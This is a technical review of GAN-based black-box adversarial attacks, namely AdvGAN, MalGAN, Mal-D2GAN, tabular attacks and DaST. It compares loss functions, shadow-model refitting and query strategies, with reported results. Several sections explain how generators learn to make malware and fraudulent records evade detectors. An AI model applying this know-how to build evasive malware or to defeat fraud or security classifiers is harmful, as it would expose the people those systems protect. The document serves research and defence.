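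In a black-box attack, an image altered with $\kappa = 0$ may lie barely past the shadow model's boundary, where a slight mismatch between the models is enough for the target to classify it correctly. An attacker can require a safety margin instead. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) counts a high-confidence attack as successful only if the difference falls below $-\kappa$. AdvGAN's formula has $+\kappa$. The sign makes no difference at zero, but with a positive $\kappa$ the loss would stop pushing the image before its class changed.

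The realism loss is the GAN game described earlier, with altered images in place of images made from noise:

$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))$$

The discriminator's real images come from the same class as the original image. If they came from all ten digits, the discriminator would accept a 4 that the generator had redrawn as a perfect 9. When they are all 4s, it is likely to reject that image.

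In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which earlier work had found more stable. The logarithmic loss gives the generator only a small gradient when the discriminator easily detects the altered images. If $D = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1, the derivative of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$. At $D = 0.01$, the gradient is therefore only −0.01. With a squared error on the raw score, $(s - 1)^2$, the gradient at $s = 0$ is −2.

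The third loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$$

If the attacker sets $c$ to 3, a perturbation of length 2.5 incurs no penalty and one of length 3.4 incurs a penalty of 0.4. The generator can still exceed the limit when that lowers the other losses enough to offset the penalty. The penalty applies to the perturbation's $L_2$ length, whereas the experiments cap the change to each pixel. Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they enforced the cap, but clipping the output would work.

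The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

Without the misclassification loss, the best generator would leave the image unchanged, because an unaltered image is perfectly realistic and its perturbation has zero length. Without the hinge loss, the generator could replace a 4 with a different, oddly written 4 that the shadow model misreads, and the discriminator would have no basis for classifying it as fake. Without the realism loss, the generator could add conspicuous patterns within the size limit set by the hinge loss. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the losses, but the paper doesn't report their values or that of $c$.

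### Testing the losses separately

Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of the objective on MNIST in the semi-whitebox setting, all with a budget of 0.3 per pixel:

| Objective | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Misclassification loss plus the plain $L_2$ length | 86.2% |
| Misclassification loss plus the hinge loss | 91.1% |
| All three losses | 98.3% |

The hinge helps because it penalizes only perturbations longer than $c$. A plain length penalty applies to every perturbation, however small, so it pushes the generator to make perturbations smaller than the attack allows.

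The gain from the discriminator is more surprising, because requiring realism restricts the generator and would be expected to make it fool the classifier less often. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the gain. They report one figure per version, with no repeated runs, and show two weights in the full objective but none in the two simpler ones, so some of the 7-point gain may come from better tuning. Still, the result shows that the discriminator need not make the attack weaker.

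### Speed, and whether people notice

AdvGAN generates 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, but this excludes training time, which Xiao and colleagues don't report. The target class $t$ is part of the loss, not an input to the generator, so the method as written needs a separate generator for each target class. The fast generation makes up for the training time when an attacker has many inputs and few target classes.

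To test realism, Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception_v3, an image classifier, using 100 photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, from an ImageNet-compatible set. Each attack targeted a random wrong class and changed each pixel by at most 0.01. All the attacks succeeded. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw pairs of original and altered images for two seconds and chose the more realistic image in each pair. In 500 choices, they picked the altered image 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

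Those examples came from a generator trained with full access to Inception_v3. The study didn't ask people to judge the black-box examples, which had much larger budgets. It also didn't include images from an attack without a discriminator, so the small budget may explain the result more than the realism loss does.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give some idea of how much the perturbation budget affects whether people notice an attack. They asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed, using attacks that had no discriminator. People almost always missed perturbations of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest tested. They spotted those of 4/255 most of the time and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. AdvGAN's limit of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, near the lower end of this range, but its CIFAR-10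 attacks used 8/255. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Redgrave and Czajka first told people what to look for and showed them examples, and CIFAR-10 images are far smaller than the bird photographs.

A result near 50% also doesn't prove that people see no difference. With 500 independent choices, a 95% confidence interval around 49.4% runs from about 45% to 54%, which leaves room for a slight preference either way. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they will tolerate, then recruit enough people to show that the true difference is smaller. They also recommend attention checks and tests for colour blindness. In their study of 346 participants, six attacks that alter colours or use diffusion models, with no limit on pixel changes, all failed to produce imperceptible images. This suggests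 that it is hard to make images look natural without a tight limit on pixel changes.

### Inputs that are only zeros and ones

The generator in Hu and Tan's MalGAN can only switch some of a program's 160 features from 0 to 1, whereas a generator for images can change each pixel by a tiny amount.

MalGAN's generator takes the program's feature vector $m$ and ten random numbers $z$ between 0 and 1. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and outputs a vector $o$ of 160 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding $o$ at 0.5 gives a binary vector $o'$. An element-wise OR combines $o'$ with $m$ to give $m' = m \,|\, o'$, which keeps all the program's features and adds the ones the generator chose.

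The rounding creates a difficulty for training. A slight change in $o$ almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient through this step is zero nearly everywhere, and the generator would learn nothing. When they update the generator, Hu and Tan therefore skip the rounding and give the substitute detector the element-wise maximum, $\max(m, o)$. An example with five features shows the difference:

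| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector $m$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator's output $o$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Altered vector $m \,\vert\, o'$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training version $\max(m, o)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient reaches the generator | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Features 1 and 4 are already present, so the generator's output for them has no effect and gets no gradient. Feature 3 shows the weakness of the shortcut, because its value of 0.4 may help fool the substitute detector during training but rounds to 0 in the final vector. Nothing in the loss pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, so the generator may rely on fractional values that the real detector never receives.

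The random numbers $z$ allow the generator to vary its outputs, which could help against a detector that recognises particular altered vectors, but the loss doesn't reward variety. A generator that ignored $z$ and always returned the same successful vector would have just as low a loss, and Hu and Tan don't measure how varied the outputs are.

The generator minimises the average of $\log D(\max(m, o))$, where $D$ is now the substitute detector's probability that the program is malware. The derivative with respect to the substitute's logit is $1 - D$, which is 0.01 when the substitute is 99% sure that the program is malware and approaches 1 as it becomes sure that the program is benign. The generator therefore learns slowly from its worst failures and keeps getting large gradients from examples that already succeed. By contrast, an example stops contributing to AdvGAN's margin loss once it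 succeeds.

### One judge or two

MalGAN has no separate discriminator like AdvGAN's and uses the substitute detector instead. When the generator succeeds, an ordinary discriminator would learn to reject the new fakes. MalGAN's substitute learns from the target's labels, so if an altered program fools the target, the substitute learns to classify it as benign too, confirming the generator's success.

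MalGAN also does nothing to keep the altered vectors close to ordinary programs, whereas AdvGAN's discriminator pulls altered images towards the real data. Nor does MalGAN limit the number of added features. Hu and Tan regard this freedom as a strength, because a classifier is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, and their generator can move malware far away from those.

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and attacked six kinds of detector. When MalGAN and a random forest detector trained on the same data, the proportion of test malware that the detector caught fell from 95.38% to 0.19%. With separate training data, it fell from 94.95% to 0.80%. Logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network and a vote among the detectors caught almost nothing in either case. Decision trees caught the most, at 2.11% with separate data. Hu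 and Tan suggest that tree-based detectors are harder for a neural network to copy.

Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, put the missing discriminator back. Their method keeps the substitute detector and adds a second one, which learns to tell benign programs from the generator's outputs. The loss for the two detectors is

$$L_D = \alpha L_{D_1} + (1 - \alpha) L_{D_2}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

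where $L_{D_1}$ measures the substitute's disagreement with the target and $L_{D_2}$ measures the second detector's errors. The generator tries to make the detectors' output low. Hoang and colleagues also re-ran MalGAN on their own 20,000 samples and found it much weaker than Hu and Tan had. The table gives the percentage of altered test malware that each detector still caught, with shared training data throughout:

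| Detector | MalGAN, Hu and Tan | MalGAN, re-run by Hoang and colleagues | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.19 | 31.80 | 2.38 |
| Logistic regression | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Decision tree | 0.16 | 6.33 | 0.10 |
| Support vector machine | 0.00 | 5.20 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.00 | 37.15 | 0.18 |
| Gradient boosting | not tested | 51.33 | 0.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | not tested | 61.31 | 0.16 |

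The re-run used a different set-up, so it isn't strictly a failed replication. Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100 and saw detection by a random forest approach zero only near the 40th. The programs and features differed too. But the gap in results shows that the near-zero rates depend on the set-up, and that an attacker with less data or time may do far worse.

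The improvement is harder to attribute to the second detector, because Mal-D2GAN also has a deeper generator than the original MalGAN and uses a least-squares loss. Mal-LSGAN, an earlier variant with a least-squares loss but no second detector, reduced the random forest's detection rate to 20.59% in the same tests, but its activation functions differ as well. The least-squares loss also still gives the generator a small gradient when a detector's output is near 1. Mal-D2GAN's detectors end in a sigmoid, so the derivative of $\frac{1}{2}D^2$ with respect to the logit is $D^2(1 - D)$, which is about 0.01 at $D = 0.99$, as with the original loss.

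### From altered features to real programs

MalGAN outputs a list of 160 zeros and ones. Hu and Tan fed these lists straight to the detectors, without building the corresponding programs or checking that the malware would still work. Skipping these steps matters a great deal for software but hardly at all for images, where the generated pixel values are already the image, apart from rounding.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe the gap between features and real objects with a feature mapping $\varphi$, which turns an object $z$, such as a program, into a feature vector $\varphi(z) = x$. An attack on features finds a change $\delta$ such that the classifier misclassifies $x + \delta$. The attacker then needs a real object $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x + \delta$. Finding one is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. There may be no such object or many, and for software the mapping usually has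 no inverse and no gradient. A change to a program that sets one feature may also alter others, called side-effect features, so the detector may receive a different vector from the one the generator chose.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four conditions that a real altered object must meet. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code. MalGAN's rule against removing features only roughly ensures that the object keeps its function, and the method doesn't address plausibility or processing.

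It is unclear how much side effects weaken an attack. *PAD* (2023) reports that side effects did not notably reduce the attack's effectiveness in preliminary experiments limited to one set of Android features. This result does not show whether the altered apps met the other conditions.

*Phantomware* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee an evading variant for every pair of malware and detector, because a detector may flag every working variant of a program. The proof doesn't establish how common such pairs are, but it does bear on MalGAN's results. A program with 20 of the 160 features has $2^{140}$ possible altered vectors, and the generator may pick any of them, whether or not a working program has those features. The detection rate could therefore be near zero on vectors but much higher on programs.

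MalGAN also assumes that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could work this out from the detector's responses to test programs. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues object in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Malware Binaries Detection with GAN* (2020) that such an attack becomes useless if the guess is wrong or the defender changes the features. They add that many newer detectors don't use hand-picked features.

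### Records with rules

The same difficulty arises with tabular data, such as loan applications or logs of network traffic. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers about attacks on such data. An attacker cannot change some entries, such as a date of birth, and must keep every entry's type and range. Entries must also agree with one another, so total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. MalGAN's OR operation protects existing features and produces only zeros and ones, but it has no rule about which features must occur together.

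The usual norms are little help here because a small change to the input can change the correct answer. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry, but it makes rejection the correct decision. An attack that counted this rejection as a success would be treating a correct classification as an error.

Of the 14 attacks in the review that train a network to produce altered records, 12 use GANs, mostly against cybersecurity systems. The reviewers found that these papers make small changes to the same design and seldom compare their results with one another. The only direct comparison they point to is in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024).

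That comparison applies AdvGAN's recipe to four existing generators of tabular data. Each generator takes a real record and minimises its own original loss together with a misclassification loss and a penalty on the size of the change. A repair layer then checks the output against the rules, written as linear inequalities, and makes the smallest change that satisfies them. An altered record counts as a success only if it obeys the rules, stays close to the original and is misclassified by the target model. The attacks trained directly against the target model, so the results include no error from a shadow model.

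Only one of the four generators clearly raised the error rates: AdvWGAN, based on a GAN whose discriminator gives a score instead of a probability. The table shows its success against one of the three target networks on four data sets:

| | URL | WiDS | Heloc | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without any attack | 4% | 19% | 28% | 24% |
| AdvWGAN | 73% | 3% | 31% | 30% |
| AdvWGAN, outputs repaired afterwards | 73% | 7% | 93% | 70% |
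| MOEVA, a genetic search for each record | 86% | 45% | 99% | 92% |

On Heloc, the repair tripled the success rate, so most of the generator's failures there evidently came from broken rules rather than correct answers by the classifier. On WiDS, the attack did worse than leaving the records unchanged. Across all targets and data sets, the genetic search had or tied for the highest success rate in 9 of 12 cases.

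The generator's advantage is speed. AdvWGAN took between one and five minutes to train and at most 0.1 seconds to produce its examples. Training with the repair layer built in took up to 25 minutes, but the trained generator produced examples almost as quickly. For tabular data, a generator takes less time per record than a search but usually finds fewer valid adversarial examples.

*Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* (2025) adapts the weighted loss to train a generator that alters feature vectors from attacks on drones. Its loss also has three terms, for misclassification, similarity and the GAN objective. But its similarity term compares the altered vector with benign data, while AdvGAN's hinge loss keeps the altered input near the original. Comparing with benign data may make the vector less conspicuous, but it may also remove the features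 that made the original an attack, and the similarity loss could still be low if that happened.

In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) train a generator to turn random numbers into synthetic insurance claims instead of altering an original claim. A surrogate model's outputs guide the training. They report a 99% success rate against two fraud detectors, one of them a neural network with 75% accuracy. The data set has only 1,000 records, and its most influential features include incident severity and vehicle claim size, which suggests that the data cover car insurance, not medical insurance as the title says.

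The synthetic claims are made from noise and involve no actual fraud, so the 99% doesn't measure how many fraudulent claims the detector missed. Pang and Li also don't report checking that the synthetic claims are possible, for example that their amounts add up. MalGAN at least starts from real malware and keeps all of its features.

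## Updating the two networks in turn

A generator trained against a fixed shadow model learns to fool that model, but gets no feedback on whether its altered inputs also fool the target. AdvGAN and MalGAN therefore keep querying the target while the generator trains, and refit the shadow model to the answers. Xiao and colleagues call this dynamic distillation. They compare it with static distillation, in which the attacker trains the shadow model once on ordinary images and leaves it unchanged.

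### One iteration of AdvGAN

Dynamic distillation starts with a shadow model $f_0$ that the attacker has already fitted to the target's answers on ordinary images. Iteration $i$ begins with the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$, which train against the fixed shadow model $f_{i-1}$:

$$G_i, D_i = \arg\min_G \max_D \; L_{adv}^{f_{i-1}} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

The three losses are the same as in the previous section, and the superscript shows which shadow model the misclassification loss uses. This half of the iteration starts from the generator's weights at the end of the previous iteration and needs no queries.

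The attacker then fixes the generator, sends the altered images $x' = x + G_i(x)$ to the target $b$ and refits the shadow model:

$$f_i = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \mathcal{H}\big(f(x), b(x)\big) + \mathcal{H}\big(f(x'), b(x')\big) \Big]$$

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy on ordinary images and the right-hand term is the same loss on altered ones, with equal weight. The target's outputs for the ordinary images don't change, so the attacker can store them and make new queries only for altered images. The shadow model also continues training from its previous weights.

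The altered images correct the copy where the generator is working, and the ordinary images keep it accurate elsewhere. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a similar alternation in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, with gradient methods instead of a generator. They note that a substitute trained only on adversarial examples after its initial training starts to perform poorly on clean data, so they alternated between clean and adversarial examples. They explain that the clean data must come first because their attacker has only a small labelled set, 100 digits in the MNIST experiments, which makes the substitute very inaccurate at the start. Adversarial examples made with it at that stage don't lie on the target's decision boundaries, so querying the target with them would reveal little about where those boundaries are.

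Xiao and colleagues write each update as a full minimisation. In practice, each update must stop after some number of training steps, but they don't report that number, the number of iterations or the number of queries.

### Why a fixed copy fails

The generator can fool the shadow model by pushing an image across a boundary that the shadow model shares with the target, or across one that the shadow model has misplaced. Both lower the misclassification loss equally, so the loss cannot be used to tell them apart. A misplaced boundary may also be closer to the original image, in which case the penalties on large or unrealistic changes favour crossing it. The generator therefore tends to move images into regions where nobody has compared the shadow model with the target.

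An example with a single number as the input shows how a refit helps. Suppose the target calls every number below 4 "low" and every number above 4 "high". The attacker has two labelled points, 1 (low) and 5 (high), and the shadow model places its boundary midway between the closest points with different labels. The generator tries to turn the 1 into a "high" and moves it 0.1 past the shadow model's boundary:

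| Round | Points labelled low | Points labelled high | Shadow model's boundary | Generator moves 1 to | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.1 | low (attack fails) |
| 2 | 1 and 3.1 | 5 | 4.05 | 4.15 | high (attack succeeds) |

If the shadow model were fixed, the generator would stay at 3.1, because its output there already fools it. The failed attempt is also a very informative query, because it shifts the boundary by 1.05. A query at 1.5 would have shifted the boundary by 0.25, and one at 4.9 would have shifted it by only 0.05, in the wrong direction.

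Successful attempts also help. If the target's boundary were at 2, the first move to 3.1 would succeed, and the refit would put the shadow model's boundary at 2.05. The generator could then make a much smaller change, to 2.15. A refit can even show that an attack is impossible. If the target's boundary were at 4 and the perturbation budget were 2.5, no allowed change to the input of 1 could succeed, but a move to 3.1 would still succeed against a fixed copy.

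AdvGAN refits the shadow model on the ordinary images and the generator's current outputs, and its formula has no term for outputs from earlier iterations. After the second round of the example, the labelled points would be 1, 4.15 and 5. A shadow model trained on these from scratch would put its boundary at 2.575, and the generator's next attempt, at 2.675, would fail. Continuing from the previous weights reduces this risk, because the old boundary at 4.05 already classifies all three points correctly and training is unlikely to move it far. *Contract And Conquer* avoids the problem by keeping every failed example in the training set.

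On a number line, the answer at 3.1 determines the answer for everything between 1 and 3.1. But a 784-pixel image can change in so many directions that the generator can use a slightly different pattern to avoid a point where the shadow model has been corrected. The shadow model therefore needs answers for many altered images, and new answers whenever the generator changes its pattern.

### How much AdvGAN gains from the updates

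Xiao and colleagues compared static and dynamic distillation on five target models. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Target model | Static | Dynamic | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 62.7 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 23.5 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% | 68.5 |

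The paper's text compares the dynamic results with static rates of 30% and 10%, the lowest for each data set. The static attack already worked well against model C, possibly because the shadow model has the same architecture. Two networks of the same design, one trained to copy the other, are more likely to agree on inputs that neither has seen. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the static attack was also twice as successful against B as against A, and neither has the same architecture as the shadow model.

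The static rates on MNIST differ by 57 points, but the dynamic rates differ by only 4. Refitting therefore seems to make up for most of the harm from guessing the target's architecture wrong, which matters to an attacker who can't find out what it is. Xiao and colleagues don't name a different architecture for the shadow model on CIFAR-10. If they used model C's simple design there too, the shadow model may have had too little capacity, which would explain part of the poor static result.

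Dynamic distillation also gives the shadow model more queries and more training, which weakens the comparison. A fairer control would let the static shadow model make the same number of queries with other images, such as ordinary ones with random noise added. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from querying the generator's outputs. Xiao and colleagues also report only one figure for each case, but gains of more than 60 points on three of the five targets are too large to dismiss as chance variation between runs.

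The updates close only part of the gap in success rate between the black-box attack and one that uses the target's weights. Against the Wide ResNet, a generator trained directly on the target succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for dynamic distillation.

AdvGAN's generator gets all its gradients from the shadow model, so the generated examples must transfer to the target to succeed. Dynamic distillation makes transfer to this particular target more likely by training the shadow model on the target's outputs for those examples. Xiao and colleagues describe AdvGAN as a black-box attack that doesn't depend on transferability, which is therefore true only in a limited sense.

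### MalGAN's training loop

Hu and Tan had already alternated the two updates in MalGAN, in the opposite order. Each pass through their loop takes a small batch of malware, lets the generator alter it, adds a batch of benign programs and has the target detector label them all. The substitute detector then takes one gradient step towards those labels, and the generator takes one gradient step against the updated substitute. The main differences are:

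| | AdvGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Updated first in each iteration | Generator and discriminator | Substitute detector |
| Size of an update | Written as a full minimisation | One gradient step on a small batch |
| Shadow model at the start | Already fitted on ordinary images | No separate fitting beforehand |
| Shadow model's training data | Ordinary images of all classes, and altered images | Benign programs and altered malware |

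In a long loop, the order of the two updates matters only at the beginning and the end. MalGAN has to train the substitute first, because an untrained substitute would give the generator useless gradients. At the end, MalGAN updates the generator after the target's last labels have come in, so the target has not labeled the final generator's outputs. Hu and Tan solve this by measuring the detection rate on separate validation programs and keeping the generator from the epoch with the lowest rate. These measurements require queries to the target beyond those used to train the substitute. AdvGAN instead ends its last iteration by querying the target on the final generator's outputs.

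The difference in training data matters more. MalGAN's substitute is trained on malware only after the generator has altered it. Once nearly all the altered malware evades the target, nearly every label is "benign", and the few exceptions include benign programs that the target flags by mistake. The substitute could then classify almost everything as benign and still fit its data well. This does little harm while the attack succeeds, and if the generator drifts back to programs that the target catches, the target labels them "malware" again. AdvGAN's shadow model is also trained on ordinary images of every class, which keep its other boundaries in place throughout.

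### What MalGAN's control experiment separates

Hu and Tan also tested what happens without a generator. They adapted a gradient-based search that adds one feature at a time to a program until it passes as benign or there is nothing left to add. The target was a random forest, and the search took its gradients from a substitute neural network. In one version, the substitute stayed fixed after training on the original programs. In another, Hu and Tan retrained it at every step on the current altered versions of all the training programs. The table gives the proportion of malware that the forest detected:

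| Attack on the random forest | Training programs | Test programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.62% | 95.38% |
| Gradient search, fixed substitute | 93.52% | 90.96% |
| Gradient search, retrained substitute | 46.18% | 90.12% |
| MalGAN | 0.20% | 0.19% |

In the first and last rows, the forest and MalGAN share a training set. Hu and Tan don't say which split of the data they used for the search, but MalGAN's rates were also below 1% with separate training sets.

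The two versions of the search differ only in whether the substitute is retrained, so comparing them isolates the effect of retraining. Retraining halved the detection rate on the programs whose altered versions the forest had labelled, but lowered it by less than one percentage point on new test programs. Hu and Tan say the fixed substitute fails because the altered programs become so unlike the original ones that it no longer approximates the forest. They say the retrained substitute fails on the test programs because the altered programs have such an odd distribution that what it learns from them doesn't generalise.

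MalGAN differs from the retrained search in several ways. A generator that can add many features together replaces the search, the substitute learns from fresh batches over as many as 100 epochs, and Hu and Tan keep the best epoch. They credit the generator's capacity for complex transformations. A simpler possible explanation is that the generator changes all programs in similar ways. The search treats each program separately and may change each one differently, whereas the generator applies the same weights to all programs and may add much the same features to each. Altered test programs would then be close to altered training programs, where the substitute is already accurate. Hu and Tan don't report which features the generator adds, so their results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

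Their experiment did not include a generator trained against a fixed substitute. AdvGAN tested this static setup on images and reported success rates between 10% and 87%. Together, the two papers suggest that an attacker needs both the generator and updates to the substitute, but the evidence comes from different kinds of data and from a search that may have been weak.

The re-run of MalGAN by Hoang and colleagues supports the original finding that the jointly trained generator works about as well on new programs as on those it trained with. Their detection rates were much higher than Hu and Tan's, but almost the same on training and test programs: 31.68% and 31.80% for a random forest, and 35.09% and 37.15% for a neural network. The difference was at most about two points for all eight detectors. The search with a retrained substitute, by contrast, did not work as well on new programs as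 on those used in training.

Later variants relax some of MalGAN's assumptions. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) describes Improved MalGAN, which trains the generator and the detector with different lists of system functions, whereas the original uses the same list for both. Another attack, GAPGAN, also trains a network to imitate the target, but adds a block of data to the program file instead of changing a feature list. It evaded the detector MalConv every time with additions equal to 2.5% of the file's length. The survey doesn't compare either attack with a version that keeps the copy of the target fixed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the updates.

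### The link to active learning

In active learning, a learner chooses which examples to have labeled, usually because labels are expensive. An attacker training a shadow model is in the same position, since each label requires a query to the target. Papernot and colleagues' substitute training already fits this description. In each round, the attacker moves existing inputs a fixed step along the substitute's gradient, queries the target for labels and retrains the substitute. *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) describes this as alternately enlarging the training set and updating the substitute, and uses active learning to reduce the number of queries.

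Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, tested which queries are most useful for training a copy. They started with 100 images, ten of each class, and created more by attacking the current copy with one of six white-box methods. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for a small change that crosses the copy's boundary, while FGSM takes one step of fixed size, which may not reach it. The table shows two measures after 6,400 queries. "Agreement" is how often the copy's answer matches the target's on the data set. "Target accuracy" is the target's accuracy on FGSM examples made with the finished copy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

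| Method for creating queries | MNIST, agreement | MNIST, target accuracy | CIFAR-10, agreement | CIFAR-10, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 12.9% | 77.6% | 39.6% |
| DeepFool | 87.4% | 8.0% | 75.1% | 27.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.7% | 6.9% | 71.6% | 36.8% |

With the same number of queries for every method, the queries that crossed the boundary led to stronger attacks on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, they did so even though the copies agreed with the target less often, so the benefit must come from where the copies agree with the target, not how often. This indirectly supports dynamic distillation, because AdvGAN's generator also trains until its outputs cross the shadow model's boundary. It also partly makes up for the lack of a comparison with equal numbers of queries in Xiao and colleagues' work.

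Li, Yi and Zhang then queried only ten of the candidate images in each round. One rule picks the images for which the substitute's two highest probabilities are closest. AdvGAN's loss has a similar effect without any selection. With $\kappa = 0$, it stops pushing an image as soon as the chosen class becomes the most probable, so many of the generator's outputs probably lie just past the boundary, where the two highest probabilities are nearly equal. MalGAN's loss keeps rewarding greater confidence, so its queries may be less useful for training the substitute.

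Choosing only the most uncertain images can concentrate the queries in a small part of the input space. When Li, Yi and Zhang also favoured images far from those already queried, they needed 600 queries to reduce the target's accuracy on MNIST to 10%, against more than 1,600 with uncertainty alone and more than 10,000 without active selection. Their CIFAR-10 result is harder to accept, because they report reaching 10% with 400 selected queries created by the Carlini and Wagner attack, while a copy trained on 25,600 such queries without selection reduced accuracy only to 33.8%.

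### When refitting makes the copy worse

Suya and colleagues classify attacks that improve a surrogate with labelled queries as "hybrid attacks" and write that this can make the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer significantly better. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) shows that it can also make them transfer worse. That study started with three local models for each data set and attacked images one at a time with AutoZOOM or NES, two search methods that estimate the target's gradient from queries. It then retrained the local models on the images and labels from these searches.

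The researchers measured how often targeted adversarial examples made with the local models fooled the target on 1,000 new images, averaged over five runs. In one version, the search began at the original image. In another, it began at an adversarial example that already fooled the local models:

| Training of the local models | MNIST, AutoZOOM | MNIST, NES | CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | CIFAR-10, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
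| No retraining | 60.6% | 60.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Retrained, search from the original image | 64.4% | 77.9% | 8.6% | 33.4% |
| Retrained, search from an adversarial example | 74.7% | 76.9% | 19.7% | 40.7% |

Retraining helped on MNIST but did serious harm on CIFAR-10, where AdvGAN's updates had helped most. The researchers have no firm explanation. They suspect that the images from a search are too similar to its starting image for the models to learn much from them, and that CIFAR-10 models learn better from typical images than from unusual ones.

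The set-up differs from AdvGAN's in ways that could matter. The retraining began with 1,000 ordinary images and added search images until there were 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so the search images could far outnumber the ordinary ones, whereas AdvGAN weights the two equally. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* also proposes mixing in ordinary images as a remedy, along with leaving some of the local models unchanged. The local models were also much better before retraining than AdvGAN's static shadow model, so they had more room to get worse.

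The starting point of the search also mattered. In three of the four cases, retraining worked better, or did less damage, when the search began at an adversarial example for the local models. Queries from such a search are closer to those a generator would send, which fits the idea that a copy should learn from inputs where the attack on it works.

When the target resists the attack, refitting can also make the shadow model harder to fool. If an altered 4 fails to fool the target, the target labels it "4", and the shadow model learns to do the same. This amounts to adversarial training, a common defence in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* observed this with an MNIST target hardened by such training. After the local models were retrained with images from NES, white-box attacks fooled all of them at once only 25.2% of the time,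 down from 96.6%. The share of adversarial examples that fooled the target rose only from 3.4% to 4.8%. The local models had become more like the target, but mainly by becoming harder to fool.

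## Generators that invent the queries when the attacker has no data

AdvGAN and MalGAN need real inputs for the generator to alter and the shadow model to learn from. An attacker who has none can train a generator to invent them. The generator turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into a synthetic image $G(z)$, the attacker sends this image to the target, and the shadow model trains on the target's output. The image doesn't have to be recognizable, because it is only used to find where the shadow model is wrong.

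The generator therefore has a different objective. AdvGAN's generator looks for changes that make the shadow model misclassify an image. In the data-free methods, the generator looks for images on which the target $b$ and the shadow model $f$ disagree:

$$\min_f \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z \, d\big(b(G(z)), f(G(z))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two answers. The generator and the shadow model are direct opponents, because any improvement in the shadow model leaves less disagreement for the generator to find. In AdvGAN, by contrast, a better shadow model helps the generator, because more of the examples that fool the shadow model also fool the target.

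The synthetic images only train the shadow model. They have no correct label to begin with, so they aren't adversarial examples. After training, the attacker discards the generator and runs a standard white-box attack such as BIM on the shadow model, starting from a real image. "Data-free" therefore describes only the training. Zhou and colleagues name the reliance on a separate attack as a limitation of their method, DaST. The attacker also gives up the single-pass speed of AdvGAN's generator.

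### DaST's game and its label control

In each round of DaST, the shadow model takes a step to reduce the disagreement on a batch of synthetic images. The generator then takes a step to lower its own loss:

$$L_G = e^{-d(b, f)} + \alpha \, \mathcal{H}\big(f(G(z, n)), n\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

The exponential falls as the disagreement $d$ grows but stays between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues chose this bounded form to keep training stable. Its steepness drops from 1 at $d = 0$ to 0.05 at $d = 3$, so the generator gains little from making a large disagreement larger.

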